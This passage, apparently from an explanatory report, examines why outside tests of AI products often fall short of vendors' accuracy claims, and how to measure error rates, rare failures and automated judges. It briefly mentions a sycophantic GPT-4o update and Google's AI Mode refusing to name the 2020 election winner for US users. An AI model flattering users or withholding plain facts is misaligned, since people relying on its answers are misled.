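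Tuttle and colleagues argue that the single-score method makes the model look better than it is. It leaves out false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay, and patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. A weakness of the hourly method is that its results depend on how far ahead the researchers choose to look. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop when they scored individual predictions, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis in the next four hours. Epic's figure seems reproducible by the usual method, but a nurse who receives the alerts might still find them unhelpful.

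These results also apply only to the second version. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

### A children's model that lost accuracy but may have helped

A tool that falls short of its advertised accuracy, as the one in the 2021 study did, is not necessarily useless. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an independent test in two children's emergency departments. When the model's score passed a threshold, a nurse received an alert and staff then met to discuss the child. After accounting for the threshold and the time of the alert, the researchers found that the model predicted sepsis less well than the vendor had reported.

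Treatment nevertheless became faster. The average time before a child with sepsis received antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance, and the first dose of intravenous fluid came about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4% of sepsis cases, but this could easily be chance, since there were 45 deaths before and 52 in the larger group of patients after.

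The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may have contributed. The staff meetings might have helped regardless of how good the model was. Still, a hospital deciding whether to keep the system would probably care more about faster treatment than about the lower predictive score.

### An AI-text detector and a plate reader

One of the largest gaps outside medicine involved Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose content. Workado said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or tuned to classify only academic writing.

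Workado's claim of 98% accuracy might conceivably have been true of student essays. But the company was selling the product to people who wanted to check online content, and for them 53% accuracy was close to worthless. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the facts. The FTC has since approved a final order that bars the company from making accuracy claims without evidence.

Flock Safety's case is harder to interpret. The company sells cameras that read licence plates and alert police when a plate matches one on a list of wanted vehicles. It advertises accuracy above 96%. The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles and found that the system had misread the plate in 1,011 (71%).

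These two numbers measure different things, although Forrester's *Rules Of The Road*, a consultancy's commentary on the case, compares them as proof that accuracy collapses in real use. The department notes that its figure covers only automated alerts. Wanted cars are rare, so a small number of misreads can outnumber the correct matches even if the cameras read most plates properly.

Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?* explains that Flock's 96% is a rate for single characters, not whole plates. If errors were independent, Flock would read all seven characters on a plate correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷). Red Banyan is a public relations firm that advises technology companies in trouble, so it has some interest in a forgiving explanation, but the arithmetic is sound. In a court case, Flock gave a different figure of 93 out of 100 plates, which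 Red Banyan says appears to conflict with the 96%. The two figures could both be true if errors cluster, with around four wrong characters on each misread plate, but Flock hasn't published the method that would show whether they do.

Flock also says that Roseville's cameras are unusual because they are older, sit higher and farther from the road than the company recommends, and photograph only the backs of cars. If so, the 71% would be a poor guide to other cities. Flock qualifies its accuracy figures with the phrase "optimal deployment conditions", which would then have excluded Roseville, a paying customer that had used the system since 2021.

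Flock also says that only nine in every million alerts are flagged as inaccurate, a figure that the magazine Security Management could not verify. This claim looks much harder to reconcile with Roseville's records, because Roseville found 1,011 errors among 1,427 alerts. At Flock's rate, that many errors would take about 112 million alerts. Police officers may seldom report misreads to Flock, in which case its figure would mostly measure how often they report errors.

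None of Roseville's misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because officers there have to check a plate before they act. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports on an audit that found Los Angeles police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars. According to Red Banyan, the cameras had read those plates correctly, but police lists still included recovered cars. An audit can therefore find serious harm without contradicting the vendor's claims about its product.

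### Why the figures differ

An outsider's result may fall short of a vendor's for several reasons, and each calls for a different check. CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* describes a fairly clear case of overstatement, in which the company's own method undermined its claim. In most of the other cases, the vendor's number may have been right for one definition, group of users or time, but buyers relied on it for another.

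| Cause | Example | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Epic's second version scored from 0.85 to 0.94 on the same patients | Score the same cases under each plausible definition |
| Population | Workado's detector allegedly suited academic text, but customers used it on other writing | Report results separately for each kind of user or content |
| Timing | Epic's first version fell from 87% to 53% without predictions made after a blood culture order | Discard predictions that came after staff had acted |
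| Threshold | Catching 60% of sepsis took a score of 14 at one hospital and 37 at another | Show errors at several thresholds, using the buyer's own data |
| Overstatement | Flock's claim to have solved a million crimes | Compare the wording of the claim with the method behind it |

The causes often occur together, and a single re-test can rarely separate them. The 2021 Michigan study changed the definition, the timing and the patients at once, so that study alone can't show how much each contributed to the drop. The later studies are more informative because they kept the same patients and scores and changed one thing at a time.

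Published re-tests are not a random sample of products, so these cases cannot show how often vendors' claims fail. Epic dominates the medical evidence partly because so many hospitals use its software and keep the records needed for a test. TechTarget describes a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, who found 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model averaged an AUC of 0.65, and no tool averaged more than 0.79. But the search ended in August 2025, before Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues published their better results for the second version.

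The choice of which products to re-test probably distorts the picture in both directions. Failures may be over-represented, because researchers and journalists have more reason to look into a product that customers already complain about, and a finding that a tool works as advertised is less newsworthy. But a vendor that doubts its own figures has a strong reason to discourage a test, so those products may never appear in the record. In medicine, the choice of hospital also matters. Large teaching hospitals have the staff to run these studies, and their patients tend to be sicker and harder to rank. In the four-system test of Epic's second version, the two systems made up only of such hospitals had the two lowest scores, so a small community hospital might well see better results than the published average suggests.

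## Why can outsiders seldom check a vendor's results?

Someone who wants to check a chatbot vendor's claim of "95% accurate" usually has neither the conversations nor any record of what happened to the customers afterwards. Researchers could re-test Epic's sepsis model because hospitals keep records of which patients had sepsis, and Roseville's police could count Flock's misreads because they received the alerts. A vendor may also have published too little for anyone to repeat its test, or its contract may forbid testing. Even when outsiders can run a test, they may measure a different version or configuration of the product from the one customers use.

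### Documents without results

Some US cities and states have tried asking vendors directly. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, offers a form called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from one to three, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group.

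Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". The form has questions about how the vendor measures performance and what level the system has reached, but 21 FactSheets gave no results. Of those, 18 mentioned a measure without giving a number. An outsider can't tell whether such a vendor is withholding its results or never ran the test.

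The numbers vendors did give were hard to use. One wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without saying what the questions were, who marked the answers or how often a city's own staff get them right. Another reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

The FactSheets show what vendors will write in a form that may become public, and vendors may tell a customer more in private. One agency employee recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the form against it. But private answers don't help outsiders, and agencies don't always get them. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent public-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that governments lacked basic facts about their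 own AI systems, such as which data the developers had trained them on.

### Private test data

None of the evaluations in the FactSheets used a public dataset. Vendors typically described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". Suppose two vendors offer a city an assistant for building permits, and each reports 90% accuracy. One may have tested its assistant on questions about office hours and the other on disputed applications. The city can't tell from the scores which assistant is better, and no third party can repeat either test.

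Vendors have a good reason to keep test questions private. Developers can easily train a model on published questions, even by accident, and the model can then score well but perform poorly in real use. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) lists this problem among the main weaknesses of standard AI tests. A private set may therefore give a more accurate score. But a vendor can keep its questions private and still say where they came from, how it chose them and who marked the answers. It could also publish questions that it no longer uses.

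### Contracts that forbid testing or publication

A customer could test a system with its own questions, unless the contract forbids it. Ho and colleagues describe a startup that invited a prominent law school to become one of the first academic customers for its generative AI platform. The licence would have barred the school from any "test or review" of the system. The school came close to accepting this term, even though it had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI.

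The clause was removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have had more bargaining power than it expected, or that the vendor may have included the clause by default. The second possibility is more worrying for other customers, since a small firm or a school district might accept the clause without reading it closely.

Nobody seems to have reliably counted such clauses in AI contracts. Examples are easy to find, though most restrict publishing results rather than testing itself. Law Insider, a contract database, lists a clause from 24 agreements that makes all benchmark results (scores from performance tests) the vendor's confidential information, even if the customer ran the test. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Benchmarking Non-Disclosure Restriction* that customers of NVIDIA NIM, a product for running AI models, need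 written permission to share performance data with third parties, with a limited exception. Its page *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* lists a similar restriction at Luma AI, which makes video-generation tools. The site's counts don't establish how common these terms are, because it marks NVIDIA's clause as unique among 352 platforms but Luma's similar clause as a type found on 281 of them.

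Vendors of ordinary software also use these terms, which are known as DeWitt clauses. Law Insider's *benchmark testing* collects several examples, including one that covers Microsoft's .NET Framework. *DeWitt Clause*, a post on a Google developer forum, describes the terms for Google's Cloud Spanner database. Customers may test it, but they may publish the results only if Google consents in writing and they give Google everything it needs to repeat the test.

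The requirement to make a test repeatable is useful because it helps both sides find out why their numbers differ. The requirement for consent does more harm, because a vendor could approve the flattering results and block the rest. The published record would then be misleading even if every result in it were accurate.

Other vendors set milder conditions. ConductAtlas describes a term for Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon's cloud business AWS. Under this term, if a customer discloses a benchmark of AWS, AWS may test the customer's products and publish the results. This might deter a rival company, but a university with no product to sell would have little to fear.

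US federal agencies are better protected. Ho and colleagues explain that guidance from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies' contracts to let them test AI tools that deal with the public or affect high-stakes decisions. But customers who are free to test don't always do so. Ho and colleagues also cite reports that lawyers at a leading US firm tried out a custom-built AI assistant for more than a year without rigorously measuring whether it made them more productive.

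### Logs and user counts

A customer's own test covers only that customer, and claims about all of a product's users depend on records the vendor holds. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. It reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, were about elections or voting, and that about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting exceeded 5% on Election Day and that misuse remained rare.

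Outsiders could not have produced these figures and cannot check them without the company's help. In a sample of 250,000, 0.002% is about five conversations, so the true rate could be twice as high if the analysis missed five more. An auditor would want to read the flagged conversations and a sample of the rest.

Outside testers can see every answer they collect, but they don't know what real users ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. By late October, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. They took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which are a sensible guess at what voters want to know, though people may ask a chatbot different things.

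In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote stated a fact that was outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of outdated or wrong answers was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Estimating how many voters Claude misled requires knowing how many people asked it about voting and how often it answered their questions wrongly. Anthropic could estimate both from its logs, but Gardner's researchers could only approximate the error rate.

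### A product that keeps changing

A vendor may change its product before an outsider has finished testing it. Shumaker's *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark*, an article from a US law firm, warns that vendors regularly update their models, swap one company's model for another's, change how the product retrieves information and adjust its instructions. These changes may be hard for customers to detect because the product can keep the same name and appearance.

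Gardner's study seems to have recorded such a change as it happened. Over the whole study, social media made up 6% of the sources the AI products cited, and campaign websites made up 4.6%. But in October, the products cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. A tester who started in October would have failed to reproduce the overall pattern, even though neither test contained a mistake.

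Some versions are gone before outsiders can study them properly. For example, outsiders had about three days to plan and run a test of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Medical software changes more slowly, but studies of it also take longer. Wong and colleagues' test of Epic's second sepsis model came out four years after the model did.

Frequent changes also make it easy for vendors to answer criticism by saying they have already fixed the problem. In NPR's report on the voting study, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. That may well be true, but the researchers would have to repeat their test to find out. An update that makes an outsider's bad result out of date also makes the vendor's earlier good results out of date.

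Vendors could make checking easier by keeping the version that produced each published figure available to testers for some months. This is simpler for a model than for a whole product, because a product's search tools, instructions and connected services may all change separately.

### Testing something that users do not get

Outsiders often test a model through its API, the interface for developers, because it lets them send questions automatically. Entering 151,872 questions by hand, at one minute each, would take more than 2,500 hours. But the consumer app may have instructions, search tools or safeguards that the API lacks, so the two can give different answers to the same question.

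Anthropic raised this objection to the voting study, telling NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had obtained comparable results through the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate.

The two sides could settle the matter by asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day and having someone grade the answers without knowing which interface produced them. Anthropic could also report how often its safeguards appeared when real users asked about voting, and whether those users got correct answers.

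A test through the API can also make a product look better than it is. For example, it would have missed the faults in Claude Code, because they did not affect the API. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction for the difference, and they need to test at least part of their sample in the product itself.

The same product can behave differently from one country to another. In late October 2026 a user posted a screenshot of AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, declining to name the winner of the 2020 US presidential election. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, collects journalists' test results. Google's separate Gemini app answered correctly, and AI Mode itself answered when journalists connected through Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada. A writer in Britain also got the correct answer, until she made her connection appear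 to come from the United States.

A tester in Paris could thus have accurately reported that AI Mode had no such fault. The journalists showed that the answers differed by location but could not find out why. Google blamed a technical gap, but as Molloy points out, nobody outside the company can check that explanation.

### Do vendors' reasons justify the secrecy?

Most of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would set their products apart from weaker ones. Even vendors in a coalition on AI governance, which may be more open than most, gave reasons for disclosing little. Some of those reasons justify keeping data from the public, but fewer justify keeping it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

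Privacy is the best reason for not publishing logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and families, and deleting their names doesn't always conceal who they are. But privacy seldom prevents a vendor from publishing totals, definitions and error rates. An auditor could read a sample of conversations on the vendor's computers and take away only the counts. Contracts with business customers may require their consent before an auditor reads their conversations, so the vendor may have to leave some conversations out and report that it did.

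Trade secrets justify some secrecy too. One vendor described its methods as "our edge". Another feared that anything it wrote on a FactSheet would reach its competitors, since US public-records laws let people request documents that companies give to public agencies. These are fair reasons not to publish a product's instructions or training methods. But competitors would learn little from an error rate about how to build a rival product, and an auditor can mark a sample of answers without knowing how the system produced them. A vendor could also let the auditor see its private test questions without spoiling them for later use. It could reasonably object to an auditor who also works for a competitor, but it should then accept a different one.

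Legal risk is harder to judge as a reason to withhold results. A published error rate may help someone sue the vendor, and a regulator may ask for the evidence behind any advertised figure, as the FTC did with Workado. Small companies without lawyers therefore have an understandable reason to write vaguely. A confidentiality agreement reduces the risk only partly, because a court might order the vendor to hand over the auditor's report. But a vendor that advertises 95% accuracy has already taken on the legal risk and should have the evidence ready, so the argument better suits vendors that make no public claim about accuracy.

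Vendors also worry, with some reason, that buyers will misread detailed results. A hospital manager who compared the AUCs of two sepsis tools might not realise that the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Both the vendors and the agencies in the FactSheet study acknowledged that public agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical disclosures. But buyers can misread a bare "90%" even more easily, which is a reason to publish the definition and the baseline alongside the result. The risk that buyers will misread results also doesn't justify withholding anything from a trained auditor.

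Finally, many vendors build their products on another company's model and don't know what data went into it, so they can't disclose this to the public or to an auditor. The auditor would have to ask the company that made the model. But vendors can still measure how well their own product performs, so not knowing the data doesn't excuse omitting results from a FactSheet, as some vendors did.

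## Which measure should the claim rest on?

An auditor with full access to a vendor's records still has to decide what to measure. A fraud filter can block an honest customer or let a thief through, and a single figure such as "95% accurate" combines both errors. A buyer usually needs at least two numbers, and the right ones depend on how the buyer will use the system's output.

### How often is an alert right?

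A filter that flags payments as possible fraud can be measured by its sensitivity, which is the share of fraudulent payments it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of honest payments it leaves alone. But the staff who open the alerts mostly want to know what share of the alerts are right. That share depends heavily on how common fraud is.

Suppose the filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and two banks each run 10,000 payments through it.

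| | Bank where 10% of payments are fraudulent | Bank where 1% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts (90% of these) | 900 | 90 |
| Honest payments | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alerts (5% of these) | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 900 of 1,350, or 67% | 90 of 585, or 15% |

The filter distinguishes fraudulent payments from legitimate ones equally well at both banks. But if the vendor tested it on a sample in which one payment in ten was fraudulent, the vendor could accurately report that two-thirds of alerts are right, while the second bank would find that only about one in six are. Low prevalence also helps explain why so few of the sepsis alerts at Michigan were correct.

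Overall accuracy is an even worse measure when the event is rare. At the second bank, the filter classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 payments correctly, so the vendor can call it 95% accurate. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate and catch no fraud.

Whether missed fraud or false alerts matter more depends on what happens after an alert. If a clerk glances at each flagged payment, the bank can tolerate many false alerts to catch more fraud. If the system automatically freezes the customer's card, the share of alerts that are correct matters much more. The vendor should report sensitivity and specificity at the same alert threshold. Otherwise it could report sensitivity from a low threshold and specificity from a high one, a combination no customer could get.

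Some systems give a probability instead of an alert, and these also need to be well calibrated. If a system is well calibrated, about 20% of the payments it gives a 20% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. This matters whenever someone uses the number itself. A bank might spend $40 to review a $500 payment with a 20% risk, since the expected loss is $100. If only 5% of such payments are fraudulent, the expected loss is $25 and the review wastes money.

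A system can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, as EuroSCORE was by 2011. The reverse can happen too. If the second bank's system gave every payment a 1% risk, it would match the overall fraud rate but wouldn't help the bank decide which payments to review.

### Activity and outcomes

Many claims about AI products concern how much work gets done, and the choice of measure can greatly change the result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI coding tools from the first lines of code to the finished product. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on the use of AI tools. The data cover more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier.

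The three generations of tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| What the researchers counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of software | 30% |

Lines of code grew far more than any of these, to about 17 times the earlier level. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink between coding and release because people still have to review the code and prepare releases. In the four app marketplaces they also studied, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

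A vendor could therefore advertise a 17-fold increase, a 180% increase or a 30% increase from the same developers. A company that earns its money from finished software should care most about the 30%. But that figure excludes software that companies write for internal use, and the study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The developers also chose whether to adopt AI, so the matching may not have removed every difference between the groups.

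A customer-service vendor may count a ticket as "resolved" when the customer stops writing. Suppose an assistant closes 800 of 1,000 tickets this way, but 120 of those customers phone the shop instead and another 80 give up. The vendor can report 80% resolved, although only 60% of customers had their problem solved. Tests of AI agents can have a similar flaw. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one test.

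Ratings come only from customers who choose to leave them. If 50 of 1,000 customers rate an assistant and 45 of them approve, "90% satisfied" is true of those 50. Across all 1,000, the satisfied share could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%, depending on what the other 950 thought. The extremes are unlikely, and the vendor could narrow the range by choosing customers at random and following up to get their answers.

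When a vendor claims that an AI system saves time, a buyer should check who measured the saving and which part of the job they timed. If an assistant cuts the drafting of a report from 30 minutes to 5, the vendor can claim a saving of 83%. If someone then spends 15 minutes checking the draft, the real saving is a third. Users may not notice the difference. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* recounts an early-2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR's later studies could not reliably establish the current effect, so nobody should treat the 19% as today's figure. Buyers should still prefer timed measurements to users' own estimates.

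An outcome measure should also reflect how much harm each error does. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that it causes harm after any safeguards have acted, and by the size of that harm. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of refunds wrong and each harmful error costs the shop $50. Without a safeguard, the expected loss is 50 cents per refund. If a separate check stops 90% of the errors, the expected loss falls to 5 cents, though the assistant is "99% accurate" in both cases. Srivastava's wider method is untested, and the multiplication does not cover harm that occurs without any failure, such as when a system works as intended but treats people badly.

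### Right on average or right every time

A high average can also hide unreliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them several times.

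The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging about 86%. When one success in four tries was enough, all five reached 100%. The models were therefore able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that would expose such lapses, so their scores don't estimate how often a typical user gets a bad answer. Each group began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a shop assistant that handles only text might well be more consistent.

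For a buyer, the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Imagine a shop choosing between two assistants that each answer 97% of questions correctly. The first makes mistakes at random, so a customer who asks ten questions has about a 74% chance of getting ten right answers (0.97¹⁰). The second always fails on the same 3% of questions, perhaps those about gift cards, so most customers never see a mistake but anyone who asks about gift cards does. The shop could fix much of this problem by sending gift-card questions to its staff. It couldn't do the same with the first assistant because it can't predict which questions that assistant will get wrong.

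The shop can't tell from the 97% average which assistant it has. The vendor could find out by asking the assistant a random sample of real questions, each several times in several wordings, and reporting the share it gets right every time. This stricter score matters most when the assistant acts without a person checking it, for example by paying refunds. A programmer who tests every piece of code an assistant writes before using it may reasonably care more about the average.

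### Claims that failures are very rare

Some vendors advertise failure rates so low that an ordinary test could not confirm them. For example, finding no failures in 1,000 outputs would not confirm a failure rate below one in 1,000, because a system that failed at exactly that rate would produce the same result about 37% of the time.

A clean test, meaning one with no failures, puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test. For large samples this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 clean outputs, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. To support a claim of "under 1 in 100,000", a vendor needs about 300,000 checked outputs with no failures, or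 about 474,000 with one failure.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) states that at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to the product. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI made up. The investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

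The announcement includes no count of the summaries that Pieces had checked, so a reader can't apply the rule of three to the company's data. Under the rule, though, supporting the claim would have required checking 300,000 summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the product had generated more than 5.4 million, so this would have been only about one in 18. But if a doctor took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the checking would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

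Pieces used AI to reduce that work. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picked summaries at random, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a doctor reviewed the flagged ones. This is a sensible way to find and correct errors, but it can underestimate their rate, because a hallucination that the second AI misses never reaches the doctor. If that AI caught 80% of severe hallucinations, 300,000 summaries with no confirmed cases would support only a claim of under 1.25 per 100,000. To claim under 1 per 100,000, the company would need 375,000 summaries, and it would first have to show that the second AI catches 80% of severe hallucinations.

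The settlement does not prove that the true rate was higher than advertised. Pieces objected to the state's account, complaining that the press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement (Becker's Hospital Review, *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*). The terms are useful whoever was right. According to HIPAA Journal, Pieces must disclose for five years how it defines and calculates any such measure. The definition matters especially here because a company can lower a "severe" hallucination rate by calling fewer hallucinations severe. *A Landmark Case in Texas on GenAI Accuracy* mentions an alternative to disclosure, having an outside auditor verify the figures.

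### When another AI does the marking

Few companies can pay people to read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so many use an automated judge, an AI model that scores the tested system's outputs. The judge also makes mistakes, so a buyer needs to know what a "pass" from it means.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automated checks on an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The checks reported no failures in a batch of 100 conversations, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Some of the agent's typical faults were serious for customers, such as adding unrequested items to the cart or failing to place an order the customer had confirmed.

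The judge had flagged many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step. The scoring form had no category for such faults, so the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The scores did not affect the final verdict, because a conversation failed only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. A company that reported a 100% pass rate from these checks would have shown little more than that its agent replied.

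Zhang and colleagues studied one agent, using generated conversations that contained more hard cases than ordinary traffic would. Other judges may miss far less, but the study is still a good reason to ask how a vendor turns a judge's scores into its published verdict.

To validate a judge, a vendor can have at least two people mark each output in a random sample as good or bad, without seeing the judge's verdict. The vendor should first check how well the people agree. If they often disagree, the definition of a bad output is probably too vague for a person or a machine to apply. The vendor can then use the human marks to calculate the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad outputs it flags) and specificity (the share of good outputs it passes).

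When failures are rare, simple agreement can be high by chance. Two people who each marked the same 80 of the ordering agent's conversations agreed on 90% of them, but because most conversations had no defect, they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Here that is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban examined, 26 reported no statistic of this kind. Caban picked the papers to cover particular problems, so the share in the whole field could be different.

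Judges can also apply the wrong definition. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared seven AI judges with human labels on 900 answers to factual questions. Two people who labelled 300 of the answers agreed closely (kappa 0.81), but the judges agreed substantially less with the human labels, partly because of their instructions. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine". A judge that looks for anything the reference doesn't contain will flag the second half as a hallucination, although it is true. For most combinations of judge and model, agreement with people improved when the researchers told the judge to look for false statements instead.

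A judge can be too strict or too lenient, and a buyer can't assume which. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the judge and the human raters agreed on 88% of answers, but the judge accepted only 62% as correct and the humans accepted 72%. In nearly all of their disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a policy assistant for students, the judge was more lenient than the human raters. It gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while they gave 1.24.

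### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a vendor knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the reported rate. The outputs that a judge flags include the bad ones it catches and the good ones it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

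Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automated judges.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% flags 2% of an assistant's replies as harmful. The true rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.3%. In 100,000 replies, the judge would correctly flag about 1,013 of the 1,266 harmful ones and wrongly flag 987 harmless ones. The vendor's 2% is too high because the 987 false alarms outnumber the 253 harmful replies the judge would miss.

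The estimated true rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. It would be about 1.9% if the specificity were 99.5%, but zero if the specificity were 98%, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. A small check can't tell these cases apart. If people examined 200 harmless replies and found that the judge had wrongly flagged two, they would estimate the specificity at 99%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 96.5% to 99.7%.

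This limit affects real judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a judge with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. Whenever that judge flagged fewer than 3.2% of cases, the researchers had to set the corrected rate to zero. A judge this accurate might be adequate for estimating a failure rate of 20% but could not reliably measure one of 1%.

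The formula also fails when a judge flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because the corrected rate is then zero or below, however many failures the judge missed. For rare failures, it is safer for people to read every flagged output and a large random sample of the rest. In the example above, the 98,000 replies that the judge passed include 253 harmful ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain only two or three.

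Comparing two versions of a product is harder still, because the judge may make more errors on one than on the other. Suppose both versions give harmful replies 1.3% of the time, but the new one writes longer replies, and the judge wrongly flags 1.5% of its harmless replies compared with 1% of the old version's. The judge will flag about 2.5% of the new version's replies and 2% of the old version's, so the new version will appear to be harmful about a quarter more often, although the true rate is the same.

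*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting both versions with the same error rates can make the problem worse. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch in error rates. On a set of biology questions, this value was 0.38 when one judge marked one model's answers and 0.09 when it marked another's. In that subject, a shared correction could produce a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. A vendor claiming an improvement should therefore have people mark a sample from each version, with a new sample for each language, since the judge's errors may also differ between languages.

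## Whom must the sample represent?

Even a perfect judge can score only the conversations it receives. If those come from people unlike the buyer's customers, an accurate score may still mislead the buyer.

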